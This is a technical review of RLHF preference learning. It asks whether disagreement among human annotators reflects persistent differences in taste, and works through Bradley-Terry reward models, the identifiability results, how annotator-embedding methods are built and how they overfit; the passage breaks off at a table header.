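# Detecting real differences among human preference annotators: embeddings, similarity measures and cluster stability

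## Preference labels and the question of whether annotators differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a numerical score. They train it so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

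A preference label records that one annotator (also called a worker, labeller, rater or user) chose one response over another. Annotators often disagree. Some of that disagreement may come from people wanting different things, and some would appear even if they all wanted the same thing. Several research groups have tried to separate the two by learning a vector for each annotator and checking which vectors are close together.

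### How people produce the labels

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Each labeller wrote down what they thought the summaries meant before reading the post. They then read it and marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. The reward model was trained only on which summary the labeller preferred, so hesitant and confident choices counted equally.

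Annotation interfaces vary in how much they let people express. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early application of the method, had people compare short video clips and let them call a pair equal or impossible to compare. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that pipelines today often allow only a choice between A and B, so someone with no preference still has to pick one.

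Even careful people disagree under these conditions, so careless crowdworkers can't be the whole explanation. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with each other about as often (73%, plus or minus four points). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its own authors, choosing among four responses at a time, agreed about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

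### How a reward model learns from them

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard reward model from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Give each response a positive strength $p$, and let the probability of choosing A over B be A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Now write each strength as $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any number. The probability becomes the logistic function of the reward difference:

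$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. The probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to make the collected labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$. Suppose the model scores A two points above B. A label for A then contributes a loss of 0.13 and a label for B contributes 2.13, so the surprising label changes the parameters much more.

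The function $r$ takes a prompt and a response but not the annotator, so the standard model assumes one reward function for everyone. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call this assumption preference uniformity, meaning that the probability of preferring A to B is the same whoever is judging. They also prove that when annotators disagree, a model flexible enough to fit each pair independently gives a probability equal to the vote share. If seven of ten annotators prefer A, that probability is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85. The three dissenting votes still reduce the gap, so Li and colleagues' description of this as majority voting is slightly inaccurate. The majority preference prevails later, when developers train the language model to seek the higher reward.

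*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when there are many responses to rank, the fitted rewards follow the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each beats the others on average. Seven people who always choose A and three who always choose B therefore produce the same fitted reward as ten people who each choose A seven times in ten.

### Three ways to get the same labels

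In the invented table below, four annotators judge five pairs of summaries. A real dataset would not include the last column, which gives the reason for each row.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | What lies behind the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B contains an invented fact |
| 2 | A | A | A | B | B is longer, and Dev always likes more detail |
| 3 | A | A | A | B | All four would prefer A, but Dev misread it |
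| 4 | A | A | A | B | A and B are almost identical, and everyone guessed |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | A misses the point of the post |

Pairs 2, 3 and 4 have identical labels, but only pair 2 reflects a lasting difference in taste. Someone who saw only the labels would conclude that Dev has unusual taste on three of the five pairs. His answer on pair 3 is chance variation. The options in pair 4 are so close that anyone would waver, and four coin tosses split three to one half the time. If all four people judged again next month, Dev would still choose B in pair 2, would probably switch to A in pair 3, and could choose either option in pair 4. Persistent disagreement is disagreement that remains when the same people answer again.

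A single Bradley-Terry reward function can account for pairs 3 and 4. In a near-tie, the reward gap is close to zero. In a slip, A is the more probable choice, but the annotator happens to choose the other option. Some versions of the model also allow for slips explicitly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the probability of choosing the better option below 95% however wide the reward gap. Only pair 2 requires a separate reward function for Dev.

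Chance alone can produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose four annotators share the same reward function, and A stands two points above B on every pair. Each picks A with probability 0.88, and all four pick it with probability 0.60, so they disagree on about 40% of pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a real dataset with four annotators per pair. The match is a coincidence, since the 39% leaves out pairs on which people had at most a slight preference. After reading samples, the researchers attributed most of the disagreement to factors such as length and format rather than error. But the 39% alone would be consistent with either chance or real differences between annotators.

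Two results from Stiennon and colleagues are weak evidence that much of the disagreement over Reddit summaries is due to chance. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected if individual mistakes cancel out, although differing tastes would partly cancel too. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, but discussion can persuade someone to drop a real preference as well as correct a misreading.

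### Differences, a continuum, or groups

The claim that annotators differ and the claim that there are types of annotator need separate evidence, though people often infer the second from the first. Suppose each annotator's reward includes a weight on length, positive for people who like detail and negative for people who like brevity. Annotators differ if these weights are not all equal. They differ along a continuum if the weights spread out without gaps, as people's heights do. They fall into preference groups if the weights cluster around two or more values, with few people in between.

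If annotators vary along a continuum, splitting them in the middle gives two halves with different average weights, and reward models fitted to the halves would also differ. But two annotators just either side of the split are more similar to each other than to those at the far end of their own half.

The results of the largest relevant survey look more like a continuum. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India 20 everyday prompts each, with four responses to choose from. For most prompts, the researchers chose responses that leaned towards one end or the other of two scales: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression. People's average scores on these scales formed a single peak near the middle, with a substantial share of people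 in every corner.

But each score rests on few choices, perhaps seven per scale if the prompts divide evenly. Choosing at random among the three responses that counted towards a scale would give scores around the middle of the 0 to 1 range, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. So part of the hump's width is chance, and this noise could also make two groups that lie close together hard to distinguish.

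### Why the answer matters

Developers can make two opposite mistakes. One is to average a real minority's preferences into the majority's. Suppose 80% of annotators would choose a blunt answer over a gentle one with probability 0.9, and the other 20% would do so with probability 0.2. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels predicts 0.76, which is off by 0.14 for the majority and by 0.56 for the minority. Li and colleagues prove that the pooled model always fits the smaller group worse, and that its fit to that group declines as the majority grows.

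The other mistake is to build separate models for groups that do not exist. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A single model is biased for anyone whose preferences differ from the average, while separate models each learn from fewer labels and so fit more of the noise in them. If there are no groups, separate models increase variance without reducing bias.

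This drawback appears in real data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each annotator's reward into a direction shared by all annotators and an individual term. On two of the datasets described below, PRISM and Community Alignment, the individual terms did not reliably improve predictions of new labels. When a new annotator's individual term was fitted from only five pairs, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared direction alone. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that personalising could also lower scores on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%.

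Saravanan and colleagues add the possibility that many annotators had no strict preference but had to state one because the interface required it. In that case, developers should ask again with an option to abstain, rather than averaging or personalising.

### Three datasets that recur

Studying differences among annotators requires knowing who gave which label. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic HH, a widely used set of 169,352 comparisons from about 115 people, does not include that information. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that few datasets suit personalised preference learning. Much of the research therefore uses the same three datasets.

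Reddit TL;DR is a collection of summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, who reported 64,832 comparisons, mostly with one annotator per pair. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) uses a version with about 179,000 examples, with 53 annotators in the training split, 63 in the test split and 40 in both. The dataset has few annotators but many labels from each, with the 40 in both splits averaging nearly 2,000 training labels. Dong and colleagues found some disagreement among the five most prolific annotators on 49% of pairs, although each matched the majority 81–87% of the time.

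*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They rated 68,371 responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Researchers turn these ratings into preference pairs. *PEBS* (2026) uses 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants, or about 19 each. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people almost never judged the same pair.

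Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment alongside their survey but collected it separately. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, with a median of 67 per person. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly compare different people's choices among the same responses. The team also prompted the language model for responses with diverse values, because people can't show that their values differ by choosing among four versions of the same answer.

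### The usual four steps

Shashidhar and colleagues looked for groups among TL;DR annotators, starting with 21 people. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, as a reward model to predict preference labels. Along with it, they learned an embedding for each annotator, a vector of eight numbers (16 in a later run) that helps predict that person's choices.

They then compared the embeddings in pairs by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With eight numbers per person, the similarity was 0.80 between annotators 8 and 9 and −0.88 between annotators 0 and 12.

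They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which lays out points from many dimensions in two or three while trying to keep close neighbours close. Finally, they used the 16-number embeddings to sort the 21 annotators into two clusters and trained a separate reward model for each.

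## What the labels can reveal in principle

Some questions about annotators cannot be answered from their labels, no matter how many labels there are or how good the model is. Whether annotators differ at all is sometimes one of these questions. In the table of four annotators above, pairs 2, 3 and 4 had identical labels for different reasons, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. Their result is about the labels themselves, so it applies to any reward model, embedding or clustering method that learns from them.

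### One vote share, many explanations

Take a single query, meaning one prompt with two responses, A and B. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If an annotator could answer the same query many times afresh, the average score would be that person's mean answer, $m$. Someone who chooses A 80% of the time has a mean answer of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities for the query:

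- The average preference, $\mu$, is the average of $m$ over all annotators.
- Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ between annotators.
- The no-preference share, $\alpha$, is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator has no strict preference when asked, perhaps because the responses seem equally good or impossible to compare.

Persistent disagreement is different from the variance of the labels. If every annotator answers by tossing a fair coin, the labels vary as much as they can, but each annotator's mean answer is 0, so $\tau$ is 0.

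The share of people with no preference matters because forced choices hide it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places labels on a spectrum, from stable preferences to answers with no underlying preference. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference choose at random, with equal odds. This assumption favors the forced-choice format, because if those people tended to pick whichever response came first, the vote share would mix preference with habit.

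Now suppose each annotator answers once and the dataset doesn't record who answered. The labels amount to a count of As and Bs, and the probability of an A is $(1+\mu)/2$. Nothing else about the population affects that probability. Anonymous labels therefore determine $\mu$, but unless the vote is unanimous they leave the other two quantities anywhere within these limits:

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

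If 70% of labels favour A, then $\mu$ is 0.4, but $\tau$ could take different values. If every annotator chooses A 70% of the time, $\tau$ is 0. If 70% of annotators always choose A and 30% always choose B, $\tau$ is 0.84. If 40% always choose A and the other 60% have no preference and toss a coin, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.24.

The limits hold because someone who often lacks a preference can't have an extreme mean answer. If a person has no preference on a share $a$ of occasions, $|m|$ is at most $1-a$. Since $m^2$ is never larger than $|m|$, the average of $m^2$ is at most $1-\alpha$, and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the limit on $\tau$.

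Saravanan and colleagues prove that $\tau$ can take every value within the limits by constructing two populations with the same $\mu$ and $\alpha$. In one, all annotators are identical, so $\tau$ is 0. The other contains people who always choose A, people who always choose B and people who never have a preference, and its $\tau$ is the maximum. Mixing the two populations in different proportions gives every value in between without changing the vote share.

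Collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help. If two populations have the same $\mu$, any test based on such labels is wrong about one of them at least half the time.

The average preference is also a poor measure of how strongly people feel. A 70% vote share for A could come from identical annotators with a reward gap of 0.85. It could also come from an even mix of indifferent people (a gap of 0) and people who choose A 90% of the time (a gap of 2.2), which makes the average gap 1.1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, anonymous preferences cannot reveal the average reward.

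### Asking the same person twice

A second answer from the same person resolves part of the ambiguity. Call the two scores $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and assume that the second answer depends on the person but not on the first answer. Each score then averages $m$ for that person, and the product $Y_1Y_2$ averages $m^2$. Averaging over everyone gives

$$E[Y_1Y_2] = E[m^2] = \mu^2+\tau, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = E[Y_1Y_2]-\mu^2 = \tau$$

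Persistent disagreement is therefore the covariance of two answers by the same person. The same fact has a version in terms of disagreement rates. Two scores differ exactly when their product is −1, which happens with probability $(1-E[Y_1Y_2])/2$. For one person answering twice, this is $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$. Two different people answer independently, so their product averages $\mu^2$ and they disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. Subtracting one rate from the other leaves

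$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The table applies this to a query on which the vote splits 50:50.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Persistent disagreement $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

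In the last row, each person contradicts themselves with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The gap between the two rates is 0.18, and doubling it gives 0.36.

Two ambiguities remain even with repeats. The coin-tossers might lean neither way on average because they keep changing their minds, or because they have no preference but had to choose. Only an option to abstain separates these cases. Repeats on a single query also can't distinguish groups from a continuum. If people's probabilities of choosing A were spread evenly from 0 to 1, $\tau$ would be 0.33 and people would contradict themselves 33% of the time, almost the same as in the last row.

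The estimate also needs a fair amount of data. With 100 people answering one query twice, a self-disagreement rate of 0.32 has a standard error of about 0.05. The error on $\tau$ is twice that, even if the rate of disagreement between people is known exactly. The obvious method, which subtracts the square of the observed average from the average product, is also biased downwards. Saravanan and colleagues calculate the bias as $(1-\mu^2)/n$ for $n$ anonymous labels, which is 0.25 for an evenly split query with four labels.

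Comparing disagreement rates directly, and averaging them over many queries, avoids this bias. Two people per query and one repeat are enough for an unbiased estimate of the average $\tau$, though not of $\tau$ on any particular query.

Saravanan and colleagues tested whether the extra answers lead to the right choice between averaging the disagreement away, personalising, and asking again. With 512 anonymous labels per query and nothing else, their rule did little better than chance. With repeats, it identified the queries that called for personalisation, and with an abstain option, it identified those with many missing preferences. It needed both to identify all three cases reliably. The researchers generated the data from their own model, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how real annotators behave.

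### When a repeat misleads

The whole derivation rests on the second answer being independent of the first, given the person. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may simply give it again. If a share $r$ of people do so, the covariance is no longer $\tau$ but

$$\tau + r\,(1-\mu^2-\tau)$$

If 40% of the coin-tossers repeat a remembered answer, the estimate is 0.40, although the true value is 0. A population with no lasting differences would then appear more divided than the one whose members choose A 80% or 20% of the time. A longer gap between the two sessions should reduce the problem, but tastes can change in the meantime, which lowers the estimate.

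A correct estimate of $\tau$ may reflect differences other than taste. Saravanan and colleagues note that it includes any stable difference between annotators, such as two readings of the same instructions. It also includes differences in care. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a 2026 review distinct from the textbook of the same name, describes a common model in which annotators share one reward function but differ in how closely they follow it. If half of them choose the better response 95% of the time and the other half 55% of the time, their mean answers are 0.9 and 0.1, and $\tau$ is 0.16. A personalised model would benefit nobody in that population, and developers would do better to give the careless annotators' labels less weight.

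### Recovering types of annotator

When several people label the same query, their labels show how much they differ on that query. Evidence for types of annotator requires the same people to agree with each other across many queries. The usual model is a mixture in which each type has its own reward function and makes up a fixed share of the population. Recovering the mixture means working out both the reward functions and the shares.

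*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that labels cannot, in general, reveal how people's preferences differ if each person makes only one choice between two responses. The proof assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length or formality. Suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has the opposite weights, $-\beta$. One half's probability of choosing response A is then one minus the other half's, so the population as a whole splits 50:50 on every pair of responses. Even with infinitely many annotators, the labels can't distinguish a population divided over length from one divided over formality, or from one in which everyone tosses a coin.

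A single choice among three responses, however, is enough to reveal that annotators differ. Suppose half the annotators give a short, a medium and a long answer rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half give them 2, 0 and −2. Every pair of these answers splits 50:50, but when people see all three, about 44% choose the short one, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. Annotators choosing at random would choose each a third of the time. The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 theorem in econometrics, requires that features vary enough across responses and that the responses people see don't depend on their tastes.

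In practice, offering three options instead of two helps less than the theorem might suggest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. The group-fitting method predicted the two opposite types' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy when people chose between two options, and 58.4% for both when they chose among three. Models trained with the true types reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third type, accuracy was slightly higher with two options.

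Even anonymous pairwise labels can be informative about annotator types if we assume an exact formula for how each type chooses. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two types, each following a Bradley-Terry model over the same items, can be recovered when there are five or more items, except in cases that have zero probability if the strengths are drawn at random. Counting the unknowns helps explain why five items are enough. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten vote shares for nine unknowns: four relative strengths for each type and the size of one type. Four items give only six vote shares for seven unknowns.

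Labels can reveal differences among annotators through patterns that no single Bradley-Terry model can produce. Suppose half the annotators are indifferent between A, B and C, while the rest put A three points above B and B three points above C. Across all annotators, A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each. A single model with those two rates would predict that A beats C 88% of the time, but the actual rate is 75%.

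This is a fragile basis for concluding that types exist, because a similar pattern could appear if all annotators were alike but did not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, for instance because they sometimes answer at random. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that wrong assumptions about how annotators choose can lead to badly tuned language models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also assume exact vote shares, and therefore unlimited labels, on a fixed list of items. But in preference datasets each prompt usually has its own responses, and on Reddit TL;DR most pairs have only one annotator. The exceptional cases include exactly opposite types of equal size, and types that come close to this would require very large samples.

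### How many answers each person must give

Knowing which labels came from the same person makes the problem much easier. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) represent each person's taste as a vector of the same length and again treat rewards as weighted sums of known features. One comparison per person is enough to find the average taste vector, but not how widely tastes spread around it. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of tastes.

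Suppose annotators are evenly divided between those who strongly prefer long responses and those who strongly prefer short ones. If each annotator compares a long and a short response to two different queries, they will choose the same length both times. Annotators who choose at random will do so only half the time. Each query splits 50:50 in either case, but the link between a person's two answers reveals the division.

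This result limits Chidambaram and colleagues' conclusion that no finite number of binary choices per person is enough to recover the distribution of tastes. Their proof covers only one answer per person, and under Ge and colleagues' assumptions two are enough. Those assumptions are demanding, because the researcher must be able to ask about any combination of features and must have a very large number of people to ask.

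Ge and colleagues also prove that one answer per person is enough if people report whether their preference is strong. Some datasets already contain this kind of information, such as the nine-point ratings from Stiennon and colleagues' labellers. The proof assumes that "strong" means the same thing to everyone, but people may well use the same scale differently.

Learning one annotator's taste is a different problem from recovering the population's distribution of tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, to learn one person's taste, the number of varied comparisons that person makes must grow with the number of features. Their calculation assumes we know the person's exact probability of choosing A on each query. A single label doesn't reveal that probability, so more comparisons are needed in practice.

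Pooling answers from several annotators can reduce the number each must give. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) models each person as having an ideal point in a space of $d$ features and preferring whichever item is closer to it. In this model, everyone measures distance in the same way, but the researcher has to learn that measure from the answers. The measure has $D = d(d+1)/2$ unknowns, so with $K$ people, each must give about $d + D/K$ answers. With eight features, one person alone would need to give 44 answers, while 21 people would need to give about ten each.

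These counts assume that every answer gives, without noise, exactly how much closer one item is than the other. Binary labels carry far less information, so PRISM's roughly 19 pairs per person can tolerate little noise even if people's tastes vary in only eight ways.

Showing that annotators form groups takes even more data. Suppose that in one population, half the annotators put a weight of −1 on length and half put +1, while in another the weights are spread evenly between about −1.7 and 1.7. Both populations have an average weight of 0 and a variance of 1, but only the first has groups. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that two populations can match on the average, the variance and any number of further such measures, and still differ. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum and treat their types as an approximation.

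### What an annotator embedding adds

Datasets used to study annotator differences record who gave each label, but they rarely include the same person's answers to the same question twice. Researchers who use annotator embeddings make up for the missing repeats by assuming that a person's taste carries over from one prompt to the next.

The repeat identity has a counterpart for two different queries. If a person's answers are independent given their tastes, the covariance between the answers to query 1 and query 2 equals the covariance between people's mean answers, $m_1$ and $m_2$. A non-zero covariance means people differ persistently on both queries. Its square can't exceed $\tau_1\tau_2$, so it also sets a minimum for how much they differ. A covariance of zero is inconclusive, because people might differ on each query in unrelated ways.

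Estimating this covariance directly requires many people who answered both queries, but almost no two people in PRISM answered the same query. An embedding model therefore has to learn which queries are alike. If one annotator chose a longer answer about tax and another chose a longer answer about gardening, the model can give the two annotators similar vectors because both choices favoured length.

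Using different prompts, rather than repeating the same ones, prevents annotators from copying remembered answers. But it misses any taste that doesn't carry over from one prompt to another. An annotator who consistently prefers detailed medical answers and short jokes would make the same choices if asked again, yet a model that fits a single length preference per annotator would detect none. An embedding can also mistake carelessness for a taste, because a careless annotator may be careless in the same way across prompts.

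Prompts can also differ systematically between people. The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues rely on requires people's tastes to be unrelated to the responses they see. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two people with the same taste could appear to differ because one asked about politics and the other about recipes.

An embedding fitted to Dev's labels in the earlier table would represent both his liking for detail on pair 2 and his misreading of pair 3 as taste. Only the liking for detail should help to predict his next choice.

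## How annotator embeddings are learned and how they overfit

The effect of a mistake like Dev's misreading on his embedding depends on how many labels he gives, which prompts he sees and how the model uses the embedding.

### One training run

A language model first turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of numbers, $e(x,y)$. A matrix $V$, the same for all annotators, converts that list into a few scores called basis rewards. These needn't have a plain meaning, but imagine that one rises with detail and another with formality. Each annotator $u$ has an embedding $w_u$ with one weight per basis reward, and the annotator's reward is the weighted sum:

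$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V\,w_u$$

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with a list of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model. If every annotator had the same weights, the formula would reduce to the standard reward model.

Before training, the software fills each embedding with random numbers. It then repeats four steps:

1. Take one label from annotator $u$ and calculate how far the chosen response exceeds the rejected one on each basis reward. These differences form a vector, $g=V^\top\big(e(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-e(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$.
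2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to this label, $\sigma(w_u\cdot g)$.
3. Calculate the loss, $-\log\sigma(w_u\cdot g)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_u\rVert^2$. The second term is a penalty on long embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.
4. Move the embedding a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest: $w_u\leftarrow w_u+\eta\big[(1-\sigma(w_u\cdot g))\,g-\lambda w_u\big]$. Adjust $V$ in the same way.

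Suppose Dev's embedding starts at (0.1, −0.2), and he chooses a response that is 2 points higher on detail and 1 point higher on formality. The weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the model gives his choice a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, his embedding moves to (0.2, −0.15), and the probability rises to 0.56. The update would be the same if he had made that choice because he misread the responses.

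Once the model gives Dev's usual choice a probability of 0.88, mistakenly choosing the other option moves his embedding about seven times as far as making his usual choice.

Ana's embedding doesn't change, because the loss on Dev's label doesn't depend on it. His label can affect her predictions only through $V$.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that learning $V$ and the embeddings together gives a loss with many local minima. The result therefore depends on the random start, and some runs give uninformative embeddings. Their method, PReF, starts instead from a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table of annotators' judgments of pairs with a few underlying patterns. The decomposition can relate two annotators only if they judged some of the same pairs or are connected through other annotators'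 overlapping judgments.

PReF also adds the penalty from step 3. The published formula for new annotators adds it to a quantity that the method maximises, which would favour long embeddings, so this is presumably a misprint. Once $V$ is fixed, finding one annotator's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best answer.

### Where the embedding comes from and how the model uses it

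Several current designs build on models that look up an embedding for each annotator and combine it with the text. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this for classification tasks such as detecting hate speech, rather than for choices between AI responses. Its model multiplies the annotator's embedding by a weight that depends on both the annotator and the text, then adds the result to the vector at the start of the text, which it uses to make its prediction. Simply writing the annotator's ID into the text lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points across six language models on one hate-speech dataset.

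Deng and colleagues tried a second embedding that averages the learned vectors for the labels a person gave to other texts. They left out the current label because it would reveal part of the answer. If the labels were A for the first response and B for the second, this average would record only how often the person picked the first.

Li and colleagues place each annotator's embedding before the text, as if it were extra words. The embedding consists of ten vectors, each as long as the vector for one token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-J, one of the models they used, each person's embedding has about 40,000 numbers. Each embedding is $e_u=e_0+o_u$, where $e_0$ is common to everyone and $o_u$ is the annotator's own offset. Training uses every label twice, once with the annotator's embedding and once with $e_0$ alone, so that $e_0$ also works for people who gave no labels.

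The text and embedding pass through the whole network together, so the same embedding can have different effects on different prompts. It can represent the annotator described earlier, who likes detailed medical answers and short jokes. But this flexibility also makes overfitting easier, and annotators with similar embeddings may have different tastes.

A second approach infers the embedding from a person's past labels. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network whose input is a set of labelled pairs from one annotator, $D_u$. Its output is a probability distribution $q$ over possible embeddings $z$, and the loss is

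$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}},z)-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}},z)\big)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the distribution is from a standard bell curve centred on zero, and has the same role as the penalty in step 3. The method, called VPL, needs no separate parameters for a new annotator, but it assumes the encoder can infer that person's taste from a handful of long texts.

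In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL's embeddings can end up carrying no information about the annotator. The reward model then makes no use of them and predicts the same preferences for everyone. Kim and Kim attribute this to noisy labels and to the model being able to predict most choices from the text alone.

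They tested for it by reversing all of a person's choices and running the encoder again. On a simple simulated dataset about pets, the average embedding roughly changed sign with the language model Llama-3.2-3B, as it should, but didn't change with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Bose and colleagues similarly report that VPL's embeddings hardly changed when they supplied more labels from new annotators.

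The encoder's input includes the prompts as well as the choices, so people with the same taste can get different embeddings because they saw different prompts. The swap test also helps here, because any part of an embedding that stays the same when the choices are reversed can't represent what the person chose. Kim and Kim calculate that part as half the sum of the original and reversed outputs, and the part that changes as half the difference.

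PAL, a method from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, places each annotator among a few prototypes. In one version, an annotator's ideal point is

$$a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k,\qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}=1$$

and the annotator tends to prefer the response closer to that point, after a shared network has transformed both. The method assumes that everyone's taste is a blend of the same $K$ prototypes. With two prototypes, all annotators lie on the line between them, possibly without any gaps, so using prototypes is not evidence that groups exist.

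The same caution applies to the "cluster-based" version of Li and colleagues' model, which they ran with 10 and 100 clusters. Each embedding is a weighted combination of the cluster centres, so, as they acknowledge, the embeddings form true clusters only when each person's weight is all on one centre.

LoRe and PReF use the formula $e(x,y)^\top V w_u$ directly, which assumes that an annotator's weights on the basis rewards are the same for every prompt. In LoRe the weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so two annotators can have opposite tastes only if the basis rewards include opposites. PReF allows negative weights and uses the penalty to keep them small.

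Later work addresses how little each annotator's labels reveal about their preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises such methods for fitting each person's weights in isolation and giving no measure of uncertainty. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which concerns image generation, writes the weights as $G+b_u$ and assumes that the deviations $b_u$ are normally distributed around zero. This amounts to penalising $b_u$ rather than the whole embedding, so an annotator with few labels gets weights close to the average $G$ instead of close to zero. In the formula above, $VG$ is the shared direction and $Vb_u$ is the individual term, the same division that Eldagla and colleagues make.

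### How an embedding can fit random labels

To see how easily an embedding overfits, suppose $V$ is fixed and an annotator labels every pair by tossing a coin. An embedding $w_u$ fits a label if it gives the chosen response the higher reward, which means $w_u\cdot g>0$.

With only two weights, each possible embedding is a point on a plane. Each pair of responses defines a line through the centre of the plane, with embeddings that favour A on one side and embeddings that favour B on the other. Four pairs give four lines, which cut the plane into eight sectors. All embeddings in a sector make the same four predictions. Four labels can come out in 16 ways, and each sector matches a different one, so eight of the 16 can be fitted perfectly, and labels chosen by coin toss can be fitted perfectly half the time.

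Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. With $n$ pairs and $k$ weights, the number of label patterns that some embedding fits perfectly is

$$2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n-1}{j}\quad\text{out of}\quad 2^n$$

provided that no difference vector is a combination of fewer than $k$ others. The fraction is 1 for up to $k$ labels and exactly one half for $2k$ labels. An embedding of eight numbers can thus fit any eight labels, and it has an even chance of fitting 16 random ones. The table compares this with the datasets described earlier.

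| Labels per annotator | Where the figure comes from | Chance that eight weights fit random labels perfectly |
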